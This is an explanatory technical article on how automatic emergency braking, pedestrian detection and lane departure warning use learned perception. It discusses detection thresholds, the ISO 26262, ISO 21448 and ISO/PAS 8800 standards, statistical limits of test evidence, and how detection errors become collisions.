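# Safety assurance of learned perception in automatic emergency braking, pedestrian detection and lane departure warning

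## How the car detects a hazard and decides to warn or brake

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when a frontal collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted enough. Pedestrian AEB responds to people on foot. Lane departure warning alerts the driver when the car is about to leave its lane unintentionally, and lane keeping assistance, which often comes with it, also steers the car. These functions are now common. About 90 percent of new light vehicles made in 2022 had AEB, according to the rule from the US vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA (2024), that made it compulsory.

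Automatic emergency braking, pedestrian detection and lane departure warning all depend on a perception component, which turns sensor data into a list of objects or lane lines. In many cars, that component is at least partly a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers. A training procedure adjusts these numbers until the network's answers on example images are mostly right. Safety assurance means giving good reasons, backed by evidence, to believe that a system is acceptably safe for its stated use. Carmakers have long done this for brakes and ordinary software, but it is harder to do for a trained network.

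The term "pedestrian protection" has an older meaning, which covers soft bumpers and bonnets that deform under a person's weight. These features, which engineers call passive protection, reduce injury after the car has hit someone. Pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) acts before contact to avoid the impact or reduce its speed, but only if the perception component has detected the person.

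### One pedestrian, from camera to brake

Suppose a man steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A camera behind the windscreen records at least ten images a second. Many cars also have a forward radar, which sends out radio waves and accurately measures the distance and closing speed of whatever reflects them, but is poor at detecting shape. Shimon Solodkin, who directs AEB products at the supplier Mobileye, says in Driving Vision News' *Mobileye Subject Matter Expert* (2025) that radar is less precise than a camera at telling pedestrians from other obstacles. Hsu's *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems* also says that pedestrian detection relies mostly on cameras.

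A typical neural-network detector takes the image and returns, for each object it finds, a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how a widely used detector, YOLO, produces these outputs in SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that runs only in a simulator. YOLO divides the image into a grid and proposes boxes with scores for each cell. Several boxes usually cover the same person, so a clean-up step removes the duplicates. It compares boxes by intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

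A single image is weak evidence of a hazard, so a tracker links detections over time, usually with a Kalman filter. The filter predicts an object's next position from its last estimated position and velocity, then corrects the prediction towards the new measurement. *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan, 2026) describes a small system of this kind mounted on a golf cart. Its filter tracks two position values and two velocity values per object, and accepts an object as real only after it has appeared in three consecutive radar updates. This rule removes most ghost echoes, but the delay may leave too little time to avoid hitting a person in the road.

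Fusion combines the radar and the camera. Engineers have measured how the two are mounted relative to each other, so software can project a radar echo into the image and check what the camera shows there. On the golf cart, the patch it checks fills 4.3 percent of the image for an object at 8 metres and 1.3 percent at 25 metres. Small errors in the measured mounting shift the patch, more noticeably at short range. SMIRK also starts with the radar, which finds an object on a collision course, and the network then has to establish whether the object is a person. Other cars use only a camera. Solodkin expects a single camera to do very well in the US night-time tests, while NHTSA assumed that about 5 percent of new vehicles would need a radar added to meet its rule.

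The system now needs to know how much time is left. Time to collision is the distance to the object divided by the closing speed:

TTC = d / v

At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres a second, so a pedestrian 40 metres ahead is 2.9 seconds away. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012) defines time to collision the same way, as distance divided by speed. The result is valid only if neither the car nor the pedestrian changes speed, and any error in the measured distance or speed affects it. A camera-only system has to estimate distance from the image, for example from the point where the pedestrian's feet meet the road or from how fast the bounding box grows, so an inaccurate box leads to errors in both the distance and the time to collision.

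The last step is deciding whether to warn or brake. The golf cart brakes if the camera check passes its threshold, the object is between 3 and 25 metres away, and the time to collision, minus an allowance of one second, is under 2.5 seconds. SMIRK's network must identify pedestrians once the time to collision falls below 4 seconds. At the system's top speed of 70 km/h, a standing person is then about 78 metres ahead. Systems on the road generally warn before they brake. In the European regulation, a warning phase directly precedes the emergency braking phase, which begins when the system demands a deceleration of at least 4 metres per second squared.

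### One lane line, from camera to warning

Lane departure warning starts from the same camera. The perception component picks out the pixels or points that belong to a painted line, and a second step fits a curve through them as they would lie on the road seen from above. A common choice is a polynomial,

y = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x²

where x is the distance ahead of the car and y the sideways distance to the line. The first coefficient gives the distance to the line now, the next the angle between car and line, and the last the bend of the road. Fitting bridges the gaps in a dashed line and damps stray points. It will just as smoothly draw a lane boundary along a tar seam, if the step before it has picked out the seam.

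Time to line crossing is the distance from the front wheel to the line divided by the speed at which the car drifts towards it, and is the sideways counterpart of time to collision. A wheel 0.4 metres from the line, in a car drifting at 0.5 metres per second, will cross in 0.8 seconds. When this time falls below a set limit, the system sounds a tone or shakes the steering wheel. It usually gives no warning if the driver has the indicator on.

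### Which steps are learned

Borg and colleagues trained two models for SMIRK, whose code is public: the YOLO detector and an anomaly detector that flags images unlike the training data. The rest is handwritten code, including the time-to-collision calculation, a set of common-sense rules (for example, that pedestrians do not fly) and the module that sends the brake signal.

Production systems use a wider mix of methods, and their makers disclose much less about them. *How video perception works*, from the large supplier Bosch, describes software that uses deep neural networks to detect and classify pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles for automated braking and other functions. But Bosch's *Features and functionality of the multi purpose camera generation 3* describes several methods running side by side. Programmed algorithms recognise the typical appearance of vehicles, cyclists and road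 markings. Another method tracks the motion of pixels to reconstruct raised edges such as kerbs. Neural networks separate road surface from roadside, and machine learning classifies objects such as parked cars. The newer truck camera in Bosch's *Functionality and features of the multi purpose camera* keeps that mixture and adds data from up to five radars. Its segmentation, which labels every pixel, is meant to distinguish road from shoulder even where lane markings have faded.

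Mobileye, whose chips are in more than 230 million vehicles, describes its camera software in its fiscal 2025 annual report as a combination of neural-network processing and "model-based techniques, among other approaches". According to Solodkin, one current chip, the EyeQ6L, runs a network that segments the image pixel by pixel and an algorithm Mobileye calls "pathways" that finds the centre path of every lane in the image at once. The lane lines used by the warning logic may therefore come from hand-written detection code in some cars and from a neural network in others. Radar processing seems to be further behind in adopting deep learning. In Autocar Professional's *Bosch uses deep learning radar to help vehicles*, a Bosch researcher speaks of extending it to radar signals as something still to come.

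An owner or outside engineer cannot tell from any of this which method detected or missed a given pedestrian. Bosch does not explain what happens when its parallel methods disagree. Hsu calls the lack of transparency about networks and training data a central obstacle to verification, and concludes that outsiders have to judge the detector by what the car does, such as whether the collision warning sounds.

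Before deep networks, engineers designed the image features themselves. A well-known pedestrian detector of the mid-2000s tallied edge directions in small cells of the image, and a simple classifier had learned from examples which tallies a standing person tends to produce. Deep networks learn the features from the pixels as well. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) explains that they are used because nobody can specify what a pedestrian looks like in every variety well enough for a rule-based program. Deep learning reached cars in stages. Bosch's data sheet *Next generation Multi purpose camera* (2017) lists it only beside "texture", with lanes and pedestrians on separate lines. Bosch's *Better than a pair of eyes* later announced a camera with artificial intelligence for object recognition, due in vehicles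 in 2019. Hand-designed features are still in use. The golf cart of 2026 has no learned detector, and its camera check counts edge pixels.

### Where to set the threshold

A detector produces a score, and someone must choose the cut-off above which it counts as a detection. Two kinds of error are possible. A missed detection occurs when the perception component fails to report a real pedestrian, vehicle or lane line, or reports it too late. A false activation occurs when the car brakes or warns without a hazard; the press calls the braking case phantom or ghost braking. Because a missed detection happens inside the perception component, the tracker may fill the gap if it lasts for only one image. False activation refers to the behavior of the whole car, so a detector that mistakes a shadow for a person causes one only if the later steps fail to catch the mistake.

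Akula and colleagues measured the trade-off between missed obstacles and false alarms on 317 image patches, about half of which contained an obstacle. They scored each patch by its share of edge pixels, but changing the threshold on a network's confidence score produces the same trade-off. They published counts for two of the thresholds, and the counts given here for the others are derived from their precision and recall figures.

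| Threshold | Obstacles missed (of 159) | Empty patches passed as obstacles (of 158) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0 | 143 |
| 0.025 (used on the cart) | 1 | 80 |
| 0.050 | 28 | 27 |
| 0.080 | 29 | 24 |
| 0.150 | 85 | 5 |

Every row contains errors. A better detector would improve every row, but moving the threshold only trades one kind of mistake for the other. The trade-off also varies with lighting. During the day, more than three quarters of the patches that passed at the cart's threshold contained a real obstacle, but only 27 percent did in the evening, when street lights and reflections added edges. One person labelled all the patches and the sample is small, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

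The cart braked in all 33 staged sessions with a threat, but also in all 3 sessions where the objects stood beside its path. Akula and colleagues expect a higher threshold on the detector's score to reduce such false triggers. That seems doubtful, because the objects were there and the published brake rule contains no test of whether an object is in the vehicle's path.

Adding a second sensor changes the trade-off between missed objects and false reports but does not remove it. If a camera and a radar each miss 1 object in 100 and each report a false object in 1 case in 100, a car that brakes only when both agree would act on a false report in 1 case in 10,000 but miss nearly 2 objects in 100. If either sensor alone could trigger the brakes, the car would miss only 1 object in 10,000 but act on a false report in nearly 2 cases in 100. Both calculations assume that the sensors fail independently.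 Mobileye uses the same multiplication to claim a "quadratic improvement" from redundant subsystems in its self-driving designs, so its claim also depends on how independently those subsystems fail.

False-positive rates that look tiny on a test set can still be too high. A camera taking ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, and nearly all of them show no emergency. If one image in a million led to hard braking, the car would brake needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. This is a strong reason to require consistent detections across several images before the car brakes, even though this causes some missed hazards and delay.

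### Why the driver stays responsible

AEB and lane departure warning assist a person who is driving. Mobileye puts emergency braking in its "eyes-on/hands-on" category, where the driver remains responsible for the overall task, partly because nobody claims the functions work everywhere. UN Regulation No. 131 on heavy vehicles, in the text on EUR-Lex, acknowledges that approval cannot include all traffic conditions. It adds that false warnings or false braking should not be so common that drivers are tempted to switch the system off. False alarms can therefore lead to missed hazards, because a system that is off cannot warn or brake.

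The driver's presence also affects how engineers rank missed pedestrians and ghost braking. In their hazard analysis of SMIRK, Borg and colleagues judged a missed pedestrian more severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. They judged ghost braking barely controllable, because the driver has no chance to counteract it. That reasoning favours a system that is reluctant to brake. But automatic braking exists for moments when the driver has not reacted, and a driver looking at a phone has little control.

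Drivers can normally overrule the brakes by steering or by pressing the accelerator. A representative of the carmakers' association OICA reminded the UN working party on automated vehicles that pressing the accelerator is one remedy for unwanted braking, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025). But the French government directorate DGEC describes a crash in which a driver who did not know that AEB was braking pressed the accelerator sharply and so cancelled an intervention that should have continued. The working group now revising the UN rules for cars has terms of reference, dated April 2026 and published in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEBS2) reports to GRVA*, that cover both collisions with pedestrians at night and the avoidance of false activation.

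### The assurance question

A reviewer can read and check most of the steps in this chain. An engineer can verify the division that gives time to collision and test the brake rule just above and just below 2.5 seconds. The trained detector has no written rules to read, and nobody wrote a definition of a pedestrian to check it against. The system applies its threshold to the detector's score, but Willers and colleagues point out that this score is a poor guide to the detector's reliability, because common types of network tend to be overconfident and can give arbitrarily high scores to inputs far from anything in the training data.

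The behaviour of the whole car does not show whether its learned perception is good enough. A car may stop for a test dummy because of its radar, and a car that hits one may have detected it correctly but braked too late. What evidence would justify believing that the learned part detects people, vehicles and lane lines early enough and often enough, with few enough false detections, in this car and on the roads and in the light and weather its makers intend it for?

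## What a safety argument for a learned detector has to show

Carmakers set out their reasons for trusting a safety-related system in a structured argument called a safety case. For pedestrian AEB, the top claim might be that the function creates no unreasonable risk in its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, light and weather in which it should work. Narrower claims about the brakes, the software and the learned detector support that claim, and each needs its own evidence. Engineers writing a safety case use three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). All three are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them, and they differ mainly in the kind of failure they cover.

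### ISO 26262 and the search for faults

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns harm caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. Engineers start with hazards of the whole car, such as a steering motor that turns the wheel by itself at motorway speed. They rate how serious the injuries could be (severity), how often the car is in situations where the fault would matter (exposure) and how easily the driver or someone else could prevent the harm (controllability). A lookup table converts these ratings into an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the strictest development. The steering hazard is rated D, while hazards with low ratings need only ordinary quality management.

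In software, stricter development mostly means that a reviewer can trace every requirement to a part of the design, every part of the design to some code, and every piece of code to tests.

A trained detector breaks this trail at both the specification and the code. "Detect pedestrians" is not yet a specification, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Willers and colleagues add that people describe a difficult scene in words, such as dusk, a parked van or a crouching child, while a network works on pixel values. A person might not think to write down what makes a scene difficult at that level. The code is a short program of multiplications and additions, and the detector's behaviour depends on millions of trained numbers. One image runs nearly every line, so tests can reach full code coverage and still give the reviewer almost no information about that behaviour. Fault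 tree analysis, which traces an accident back through its possible causes, fails for a similar reason, because nobody can follow a missed pedestrian back through the network to a cause.

A detector can also miss a man bending down to tie his shoe when its processor is working correctly and the model is running exactly as its developers trained it. A search for faults would not explain the miss, because nothing has malfunctioned.

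Research on this problem started slowly in the car industry. In *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021) judged ISO 26262 inadequate for components built from data. They also searched the 2015 to 2020 proceedings of a leading conference on intelligent vehicles and found no paper on the safety of systems that contain learned parts. They selected papers largely by title, so the count is rough. The software volume of the third edition of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6*, is now a draft out for comment among the national standards bodies. In the blog post *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the safety certification company UL lists artificial intelligence among the topics the new edition has to cover and expects no release before 2027.

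### Harm without a fault

The case of the man tying his shoe falls under ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually known as ISO 21448. The standard covers harm from functional insufficiencies, which are limits of a design that can hurt someone even though nothing is broken. An insufficiency can be in the specification, if it omits the requirement to respond to a person lying in the road, or in performance, if the specification includes such a person but the detector misses too many of them. The standard excludes functions with long-trusted test methods, such as airbags and stability control. It covers emergency braking because that function depends on sensors and algorithms to determine what is happening around the car.

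A functional insufficiency in a detector can have no effect for years, until a triggering condition such as low sun or reflective clothing exposes it. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps that lead from an insufficiency's cause to a hazard. Suppose that a detector's training images contained few people with the sun behind them, which left the network with a functional insufficiency. One evening the sun is low, the network returns no box for a woman on a crossing, and the car does not brake. A network's error does not always put someone in danger. In one of the paper's examples, a network mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for another sign that also requires stopping, and the car stops anyway.

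ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know about them. Once a team knows about a hazardous scenario, such as low sun blinding the camera, it can add training images, add a radar, or declare that the function does not work in those conditions. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to deal with because the team has to find them first. Some always remain unknown, and the standard requires evidence that the risk from them is acceptable, as well as monitoring of the cars once they are on the road. A developer therefore has to put a limit on the harm from situations nobody has thought of, and a list of scenarios cannot provide that limit. A second edition of the standard was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

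### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

Neither standard explains how to get from a hazard to a requirement on a neural network or its training data. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) is meant to explain this. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of learned components and extends ISO 21448 for their insufficiencies. It adds a model of how errors arise in such components, a method for deriving requirements, a life cycle for data sets with its own safety analysis, and rules for re-examining the safety argument while the cars are in use.

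ISO states in the introduction that it cannot give detailed requirements for reducing the remaining risk to an acceptable level, because the technology has so many uses and changes so fast. The document sets out principles for an argument that each project has to write for itself, with no pass mark, so two carmakers could both follow it and set quite different requirements for their detectors. ISO also says that it concentrates on machine learning in general and does not go into the details of deep neural networks.

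In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for BSI, the British standards body, Richard Hawkins of the University of York (2025) sets requirements for a network that detects stop signs for a self-driving car. He starts with a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Using the image rate, the braking distance and the number of signs a car meets, he derives a requirement that the network detect stop signs correctly in 95 percent of the images in which one stands within 80 metres on the car's path. The network should also report a false sign in fewer than 1 percent of images and locate signs to within 1.2 metres. He then combines all three requirements into one score, mean average precision, which accounts for missed objects, false objects and badly placed boxes, and sets the minimum at 0.90.

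The translation is useful, but it loses information at every step. A detector that misses one in twenty images of every sign meets the 95 percent figure, and a tracker would easily fill those gaps. A detector that misses one sign in twenty from first image to last also meets it, but the car would drive past that sign without stopping. At ten images a second, a limit of 1 percent false signs allows one false sign every ten seconds on average, which the later steps have to deal with. Stop signs are also an easier case than pedestrians, because the law fixes their shape and colour, while pedestrians vary in both.

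ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026 and has abandoned two projects that would have reissued it as a specification in parts. Its successor appears to be a full international standard. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the concepts and *Part 2* the general requirements, and later parts will cover particular methods such as machine learning. ISO registered the first two parts on 7 October 2026, which is the start of drafting, so the 2024 document will remain in use for some time.

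### Where a detector's weaknesses come from

In 2020 Willers and colleagues at Bosch listed nine "safety concerns", properties of deep learning that either cause functional insufficiencies or make them hard to find. Abrecht and colleagues, also at Bosch and including two of the same authors, later refined the list to fourteen. They sort the concerns by origin: the open world, the data, the network itself, and the way people evaluate it. The papers are about automated driving, but the 2020 list also covers driver assistance, which uses the same kind of detectors. The 2020 paper is also the main source for the proposed remedies, since the later one deliberately covers only the problems.

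**Coverage.** Engineers can describe the operational design domain only in broad terms such as rain, night or junction, and can record only a finite number of images of it. Wheelchair users appear much less often than people walking, so a detector trained on ordinary street scenes has fewer examples of them to learn from. The remedy is a written data plan that specifies weather, road types, kinds of object and even camera-mounting tolerances, followed by a check that the recordings contain them in the right proportions. Abrecht and colleagues favour recording on real roads over test tracks and synthetic images, because real roads also include details that nobody thought to specify. This helps with common details, but some gap between the data and the road always remains, and the people who wrote the plan will struggle to identify what is missing.

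**Distribution shift** is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use. Electric scooters appeared after many training sets were complete, and Abrecht and colleagues expect a detector to label the rider a pedestrian. That label is good enough for braking, but a tracker that assumes walking pace could predict too late that the rider will cross the car's path. Temporary yellow lines at roadworks could cause a similar problem for lane departure warning if the training images showed only white lines. An ageing sensor or a new camera model can also cause a shift. Willers and colleagues propose that cars send unfamiliar images to a data centre, where engineers retrain the network, validate it again and distribute an update. This works only if the car detects that an image is unfamiliar, and each update puts a network on the road that nobody has driven with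 before.

**Labels and leakage.** People draw most of the boxes and lines that a network learns from. When snow covers a lane line, one person may draw it where it must run and another may leave it out. Guidelines and spot checks reduce such errors but do not eliminate them. Because the network is tested against the same kind of labels, its score can be too high or too low. Leakage means that information from the test images gets into development. Neighbouring images in a video are almost identical, so training a network on one is almost the same as training it on the other. Splitting the data by place prevents this, as in Cityscapes, a public data set that puts all images from a city in the same part of the split. Developers also leak information when they test repeatedly on the same images and keep whatever scores best, even if they never train on those images. A new test set corrects this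 only the first time it is used.

**Unreliable confidence.** If a detector's scores showed when its output was unreliable, the system could switch to radar. The scores would have to be calibrated, meaning that nine in ten boxes with a score of 0.9 contain a real object. Engineers can rescale the detector's scores, or run the network several times with random parts switched off and measure how much its answers vary. To check calibration, they commonly sort predictions into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its share of correct answers, but the result depends heavily on the number of bins. A worse problem is that calibration deteriorates on out-of-distribution inputs, single images unlike anything in the training data, where accurate scores would be most useful. The usual scores also divide all certainty among a fixed list of classes, so they cannot show that an object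 belongs to none of them.

A learned detector can be brittle, meaning that small changes in the image can cause large changes in its output. The box around a pedestrian may appear and disappear between consecutive images although she has barely moved. A rule that requires three detections in a row, like the golf cart's rule for radar, would never confirm a person whose box appeared only in every other image. Engineers respond by adding noise, blur and weather effects to the training images, testing with the same effects, and adding a second sensor. Deliberate attacks, such as a printed pattern stuck on a sign, are a separate case. Willers and colleagues report that other researchers soon broke several published defences. Training a network against such attacks can also make it perform worse on ordinary images or under other kinds of disturbance.

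Learned detectors are incomprehensible in the sense that nobody can tell from the network why it missed someone. Heat maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an answer, give some insight. For example, they might show that a detector relies on the stripes of a crossing and would do badly where there are none. But someone must also show that the heat map accurately reflects the network's computation, which Willers and colleagues call far from trivial.

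**Averages that ignore harm.** Training usually makes an average loss as small as possible:

L = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, f the network, ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer and N the number of images. Every image has equal weight. Safety engineers weigh an error by how often it occurs and how much harm it does, so mistaking a person for empty road is far worse than mistaking a bus for a truck, but the standard penalty treats both errors the same. Common test scores have the same defect. Willers and colleagues describe a car with automatic emergency braking that is travelling at 30 km/h and fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. The miss is harmless, but it counts as much as missing someone right in front of the car. The remedy is to weight errors by distance and by how many consecutive images they last. Someone has to choose those weights, and putting more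 emphasis on rare, severe cases can reduce accuracy on common ones.

Rare cases limit what testing can show. A test score predicts performance on the road only if the test images are a random sample of what cars meet there, and a random sample contains hardly any children running out from behind a van in the rain. Engineers can and should stage or synthesise such scenes and add them to the test set, but the average score over the enlarged set no longer estimates performance in real traffic. Collecting enough of these scenes by chance would take an impractical amount of driving.

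### How far failure-free tests go

The amount of driving is possible to calculate. Suppose a system succeeds in each trial with probability p and the trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. If that chance is below 5 percent, a clean record would have been a surprising piece of luck, and one may reject that value of p. The smallest value that survives, the 95 percent lower bound on the success rate, satisfies pⁿ = 0.05, so

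p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials, all passed | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

Five passes in five tests support only the claim that a car stops for at least about 55 percent of pedestrians. A car that stopped for 55 percent would still pass all five tests about one time in twenty. Most cars with a clean record are probably much better than that, but five tests alone are not enough to prove it.

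Distance is the natural measure for false activations. If they occur at random at a rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of none in D kilometres is e^(−λD). Setting this to 0.05 gives D ≈ 3/λ. To support a claim of at most one false activation per million kilometres, a carmaker therefore needs about three million kilometres without one. At an average of 50 km/h, that takes 60,000 hours, or 600 hours for each car in a fleet of 100, which a large company can manage. If one false activation occurs, the distance needed rises to about 4.7 million kilometres.

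Missed pedestrians are much harder to assess, because a car rarely meets a pedestrian emergency. If one arose every 500,000 kilometres, to take an illustrative figure, collecting the 299 needed for a 99 percent claim would take about 150 million kilometres, and no developer would let real emergencies unfold just to see whether the system brakes. Staged tests are the only practical source of such trials, but they violate the assumption of independence. Five runs at the same dummy, on the same track, on the same dry afternoon, show that the car behaves consistently in that situation, but they are hardly five independent samples of what happens on the streets. Counting images as trials inflates the total even more. A thousand pedestrians filmed for three seconds each, at ten images a second, give 30,000 images but at most a thousand trials, and fewer if the same twenty actors walked past repeatedly.

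The formulas also assume that the system stays the same. Strictly, kilometres driven with an earlier network do not count as evidence for a retrained one, so each update made to handle distribution shift discards the evidence from previous driving. In practice, developers run old recordings through the new network. This works fairly well for false activations because the recorded drive is valid up to the moment when the car would have braked. After enough rounds, though, the recordings become development data, and the resulting leakage means they are no longer an independent test.

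### Trading trials for assumptions

Few safety engineers would accept trial counts as the only evidence. Willers and colleagues consider it infeasible to cover the whole problem by brute force and want to combine field driving with targeted tests, data analysis and monitoring. Hawkins's argument likewise has separate branches for requirements, data, training and verification. This makes sense because a team that has searched hard for weak spots, tested at the edges of the permitted conditions and checked its data knows more than a team that has only driven the same distance. AMLAS, a published method for assuring machine learning, gives such arguments a fixed structure.

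This may save no driving at all, as an invented example shows. Suppose a car brakes only if the camera network reports a pedestrian and the radar confirms an object in the same place. The carmaker wants to show that the network reports at most one phantom pedestrian per 1,000 kilometres, and that the radar wrongly confirms at most one phantom in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives at most one false activation per million kilometres. Testing the network takes only about 3,000 kilometres without a phantom. Testing the radar takes about 3,000 phantoms, none of them confirmed. If phantoms turn up only once in 1,000 kilometres, collecting that many takes three million kilometres of driving, about as much as testing the combined system directly.

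The carmaker can estimate how often the radar would confirm a false detection by the camera by inserting artificial false detections at random points in its recordings. This is quick, but it assumes that whatever deceives the camera has no effect on the radar. A metal road sign with a life-size picture of a child on it would violate that assumption. Structured evidence therefore supports more than trial counts do, because it replaces trials with assumptions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well the assumptions can be tested, which is often easier than driving three million kilometres.

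Nobody knows how to combine the results of a data review, a robustness test and a fleet record, which have no common unit. They may also share a blind spot. If the data plan left out people in wheelchairs, the simulator and the image tests built from that plan probably left them out too, and three favourable results are then worth little more than one. Willers and colleagues call it an open question when a concern is sufficiently mitigated, because many of the methods produce a score for which nobody can derive the right threshold. Work on common measures has only just begun. The German standards body, DIN, lists a planned ISO technical report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, with a start date of June 2026.

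Even Hawkins's small example has this difficulty. It starts with a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and ends with a network that keeps its mean average precision at 0.90 or better on images with software-added haze, up to a haze level of 0.5. A reader can follow the reasoning from the first to the second. But working out the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles from the precision in artificial haze would require a model of how often real fog is that thick, how much the misses cluster on the same sign, and how many of them the tracker corrects.

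## How a perception error becomes a collision

A wrong output from the detector hurts someone only if it changes whether, when or how hard the car brakes. The system can tolerate some error, because a tracker can fill short gaps in detection and harder braking can make up for a slightly late start, but how much it can tolerate depends mainly on speed.

### The braking budget

A car that travels at speed v and slows at a constant rate a stops within

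d = v² / (2a)

Dividing this distance by the speed gives v / (2a), the latest time to collision at which full braking still avoids a stationary obstacle. The table assumes a deceleration of 9 m/s², close to the limit for good tyres on dry asphalt, and ignores the time the brakes need to build up pressure. If braking starts δ seconds after the latest moment, the car is vδ metres short of the room it needs and reaches the obstacle at

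v_impact = √(2avδ)

| Speed | Distance needed | Latest time to collision | Impact speed if 0.1 s late | Impact speed if 0.3 s late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 6.9 m | 0.62 s | 16 km/h | 28 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 42.9 m | 1.54 s | 25 km/h | 44 km/h |

Because of the square root, the first lost moment costs the most. At ten images a second and 40 km/h, one lost image turns a stop just short of the pedestrian into an impact at 16 km/h, and two more add only another 12 km/h. Late braking is still much better than none. *HABIT* (2025), a benchmark of pedestrian behaviour in simulated traffic, uses a curve from earlier injury research for the probability of a serious injury, with v in metres per second:

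P = 1 / (1 + e^(3.164 − 0.288v))

This gives 51 percent at 40 km/h and 28 percent at 28 km/h. It also gives 4 percent at zero speed, so it is unreliable for low-speed impacts.

The budget also depends on the tyres and the road. *CarlaNCAP* (2025), a set of simulated pedestrian and cyclist scenarios, uses a deceleration of 7.72 m/s² from the protocol of Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. At 40 km/h, that raises the distance to 8.0 metres and the time to 0.72 seconds, an increase in time equal to one camera frame.

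A system that braked two seconds before a possible impact would often brake unnecessarily, because at that point most pedestrians who seem about to walk into the road will still stop at the kerb, and most drivers will still brake. Emergency braking therefore starts later, which leaves little margin for error.

A car that starts braking early and gently can tolerate much longer gaps in detection than one whose emergency brake first acts 0.7 seconds before impact. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) calculated this tolerance for a speed-control function. Their car approaches a stationary vehicle at 54 km/h and starts slowing at 1 m/s² more than 110 metres away. Whenever the system loses the vehicle, the car stops braking and may even speed up again, but it can later brake at up to 8 m/s². Gaps totalling less than 1.97 seconds cannot cause a collision, whenever they occur. Only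 above 3.57 seconds could the impact reach the worst of four severity classes. The timing of the gaps also matters, since a single gap of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment led to an impact at 6 m/s, the same speed as with two gaps totalling 4 seconds.

### Six kinds of error

If the detector misses a pedestrian throughout the approach, the car neither warns nor brakes. Braking is then up to the driver, as in a car without the function, and a distracted driver usually cannot react in time.

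A late detection causes a crash only after it has used up the safety margin. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) delayed perception data in a simulated self-driving car. A delay of 20 simulation cycles did not measurably change the odds of an accident, while 40 cycles tripled them. Both delays brought the car about a metre closer to other vehicles, so a test that counted only crashes would have missed the effect of the shorter one. The driver has little chance to help once the system is late, because at 40 km/h the latest moment for braking is 0.62 seconds before impact, and most people need longer than that to see a danger and reach the pedal.

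A detection can look almost perfect in the image and still place a pedestrian metres from where she is. Suppose a camera sits 1.3 metres above a flat road, has a focal length of 1,200 pixels, and estimates distance from the point where the pedestrian's feet meet the ground. A pedestrian 42.9 metres ahead is about 49 pixels tall. If snow covers her shoes and the box ends four pixels too high, the system places her at 48.2 metres. At 100 km/h it then brakes 0.19 seconds late, and the car hits her at about 35 km/h. The box still overlaps the correct one with an intersection over union of 0.92, and *CarlaNCAP* counts anything above 0.5 as a correct detection. The driver can make up for a distance error only by braking before the system does. A sideways error can make the system brake for a pedestrian on the pavement or fail to brake for one in the lane.

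**Misclassification** is often harmless, as when a detector labels a scooter rider a pedestrian and the car brakes anyway. It becomes dangerous when whether the car reacts depends on the class. For example, if the detector labels a motionless person a post and the car does not brake for posts, the driver gets no automatic braking, just as if the detector had missed the person.

**Flickering** means that an object appears and disappears between images. Many trackers keep tracking an object through a few missed detections and then drop it. When the object is detected again, the tracker may have to confirm it from scratch, so the car's response can be delayed for longer than the object was missing. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), cars following another vehicle on a highway lost track of it for more than 0.4 seconds.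 When the vehicle was detected again, the controller treated it as new and braked 0.6 seconds late on average, and the cars crashed in 27.3 percent of runs. An attentive driver would have seen the vehicle ahead all along, but would have had no sign that the car had lost track of it.

An **invented** object makes the car brake when nothing is there. Full braking for one second slows the car by 32 km/h, and most of that speed is lost before a surprised driver can override the system by pressing the accelerator. The main danger is a rear-end collision, which depends on how closely the driver behind is following and how attentive they are. This explains why Borg and colleagues rated the controllability of ghost braking as low.

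Engineers filter out false detections by requiring several detections in a row, but this can also make the system respond late to real objects or miss them. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) simulated a monitor with such a rule on vehicles crossing the car's path. The monitor braked in only 1.1 percent of the trials that needed no braking, but gave no command in 24 percent of the avoidable collisions. When it did command braking, on average only about 0.05 seconds remained in which braking could still have prevented the crash, half the interval between images at ten per second.

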